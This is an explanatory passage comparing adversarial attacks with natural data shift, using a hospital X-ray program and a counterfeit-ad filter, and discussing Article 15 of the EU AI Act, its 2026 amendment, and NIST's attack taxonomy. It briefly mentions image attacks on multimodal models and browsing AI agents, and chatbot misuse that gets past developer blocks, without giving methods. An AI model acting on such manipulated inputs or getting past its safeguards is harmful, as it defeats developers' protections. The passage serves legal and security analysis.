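Websites have an obvious motive to attack advertisement blockers, because they lose money when their advertisements are removed. Carlini and colleagues list advertisement blocking among the security reasons for studying adversarial examples, citing a 2018 laboratory demonstration by Tramèr and coauthors. It fits the usual rules for adversarial examples better than most cases, because the advertiser wants readers to see an attractive picture and can get a copy of the blocker to study if it runs in the reader's browser. But the advertiser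 may redesign the whole picture and does not need the change to be invisible.

The attacks on multimodal models described earlier, including the 2025 tests of Llama 3.2 Vision and Nie and colleagues' 2026 attack on ten commercial models, were also laboratory demonstrations. An attacker might want to keep the change to a picture faint if a person will also see it. If an AI agent is browsing the web alone, there may be nobody looking, and the attacker could then use any kind of picture.

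*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems. The incidents above give little reason to change that view, because spammers, pirates and phishers all made changes that a norm budget would exclude.

### A scanner in a new hospital and a filter that people want to evade

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give a new X-ray machine as an example of a natural shift. If a hospital uses a program to look for tumours in X-ray images and then buys a machine from another manufacturer, the new images may have a different contrast and the program may make more mistakes. However, nobody has selected the images to cause those mistakes.

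Suppose a social network uses a filter to block advertisements for counterfeit goods. Sellers make money from every advertisement that gets through, so they notice what the filter blocks and change their next attempt. The filter therefore needs different preparation from a system that faces no attacker.

| | X-ray program | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled images from several hospitals and types of machine | Recent attempts at evasion, with frequent updates |
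| Testing | Average accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate results for each machine | The success rate of testers who try to evade the filter, with separate results for each method |
| Monitoring | Changes in brightness or contrast, and accuracy on a sample of confirmed diagnoses | Reports from users, copies of advertisements that got through, and accounts that keep testing the filter |
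| Response to failure | Collect images from the new machine and retrain | Retrain, limit attempts and close accounts, then look for the next method |

If the hospital checks 400 randomly chosen images from the new machine and the program gets 90% right, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The estimate stays useful as long as the machine and the patients don't change much.

A similar test of the filter may soon be out of date, because sellers can learn which advertisements get through and copy them. Suppose sellers post 1,000 advertisements on Monday and the filter blocks 950. On Tuesday they post another 1,000, half of them copies of ones that got through. If the filter lets the copies through again and still blocks 95% of the others, it blocks only 475 of the 1,000, even though Monday's measurement was correct.

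Gilmer and colleagues would advise keeping some types of alteration out of the filter's training data and using them only for testing. This shows whether the filter can handle a trick it wasn't trained on, but not how it will do against the cleverest seller, who may think of something the testers did not.

The choice of model also depends on what share of inputs are expected to be attacks. If all errors are equally bad, the accuracies in Robey and colleagues' comparison favor the adversarially trained model only when more than about 18% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which a defended model was worth using if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. Attacks on an X-ray program will probably never reach either share. Attacks on a filter might, but the attackers won't limit themselves to the perturbations in the test.

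Both systems can face attacks and natural shift. A clinic that earns more from certain diagnoses might have a reason to tamper with its X-rays. The filter will also process photos of new products, and photos in new styles, that have nothing to do with evasion. An operator who treats every new mistake as an attack may close the accounts of honest sellers.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and those in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 of the Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

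Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It also covers systems that keep learning in use, whose biased outputs could distort what they learn next.

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against tampering with training data, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The quoted phrase is close to Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example. The phrase sets no limit on the size of a change, so it seems to include an unedited photograph that an attacker picked because the model gets it wrong.

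Neither paragraph specifies a norm, a budget or a minimum score. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the definition of robustness and the related rules are too unspecific, and that the technical standards may leave much of the detail open.

The standards are also late, which is one reason why the EU postponed the requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but set new dates for high-risk systems:

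- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which were originally due to come under the rules in August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

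If the X-ray program counts as high-risk, its developer therefore has until August 2028 to meet both paragraphs. The social network's filter faces attackers every day, but it is not among the listed uses, so Article 15 would not normally apply to it. The Act classifies systems as high-risk based on the harm they could do, while attackers choose their targets for other reasons.

### The NIST taxonomy

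The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only attacks, which it classifies by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It doesn't cover natural shifts, such as a change in images caused by a new X-ray machine, because they involve no attacker.

For models that classify or predict, the taxonomy's main categories match much of the list in paragraph 5. Evasion covers inputs that cause mistakes, poisoning covers tampering with training, and privacy attacks overlap with attacks on confidentiality. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, which paragraph 5 does not list by name. An example of misuse is getting a chatbot to produce something its developer has tried to block.

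The taxonomy gives developers a shared vocabulary but imposes no duties. Gilmer and colleagues rank attacks by how much freedom the attacker has over the input, but the taxonomy does not. A developer could correctly label a threat "evasion" and still test only for small perturbations.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, discusses performance in varied conditions under the heading "valid and reliable" and adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". The division is not strict, because the second heading also includes unexpected changes in a system's environment.

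### Can the two legal duties be kept apart?

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 of Article 15 as a duty to withstand accidental problems and paragraph 5 as a duty to withstand deliberate ones. On this reading, the new X-ray machine falls under paragraph 4 and an adversarial perturbation under paragraph 5. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also lists the two duties separately.

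Nolte and colleagues point out that another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, defines cybersecurity differently. Its definition refers to cyber threats, which include any event that could damage or disrupt a system, intended or not. If that definition also applied to Article 15, an accident could count as a cybersecurity problem, and the line between the paragraphs would no longer depend on intent.

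Other authors draw the line differently or not at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes "robustness" in Article 15 to mean a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards, which Nolte and colleagues would place under cybersecurity. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts drifting data, attacks and faulty components under a single requirement. It suggests checks including stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and deliberately introducing faults. Monitoring the data could reveal a new X-ray machine, but one altered image from an attacker would hardly change the overall statistics.

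The 2026 amendment gives developers a practical reason to care about the boundary. It adds to the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The rule does not mention the robustness requirements, so a developer might need separate evidence for a failure under paragraph 4 but not for one under paragraph 5. The X-ray program's developer can't use the rule, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

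The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply. Suppose a company uses a high-risk system to rank job applications, and one applicant words a CV specifically to raise its score. The company invited the applicant to submit the CV, so the applicant may not count as unauthorised. Another applicant might write the same words without intending to influence the system. The system would give both CVs the same score, but a lawyer would have to establish each applicant's intent before deciding whether paragraph 5 applied.

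The two duties can also conflict. Using adversarial training to meet paragraph 5 might cause the X-ray program to make more mistakes on ordinary images, and perhaps on images from the new machine. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not state how much of one a developer may give up for another.
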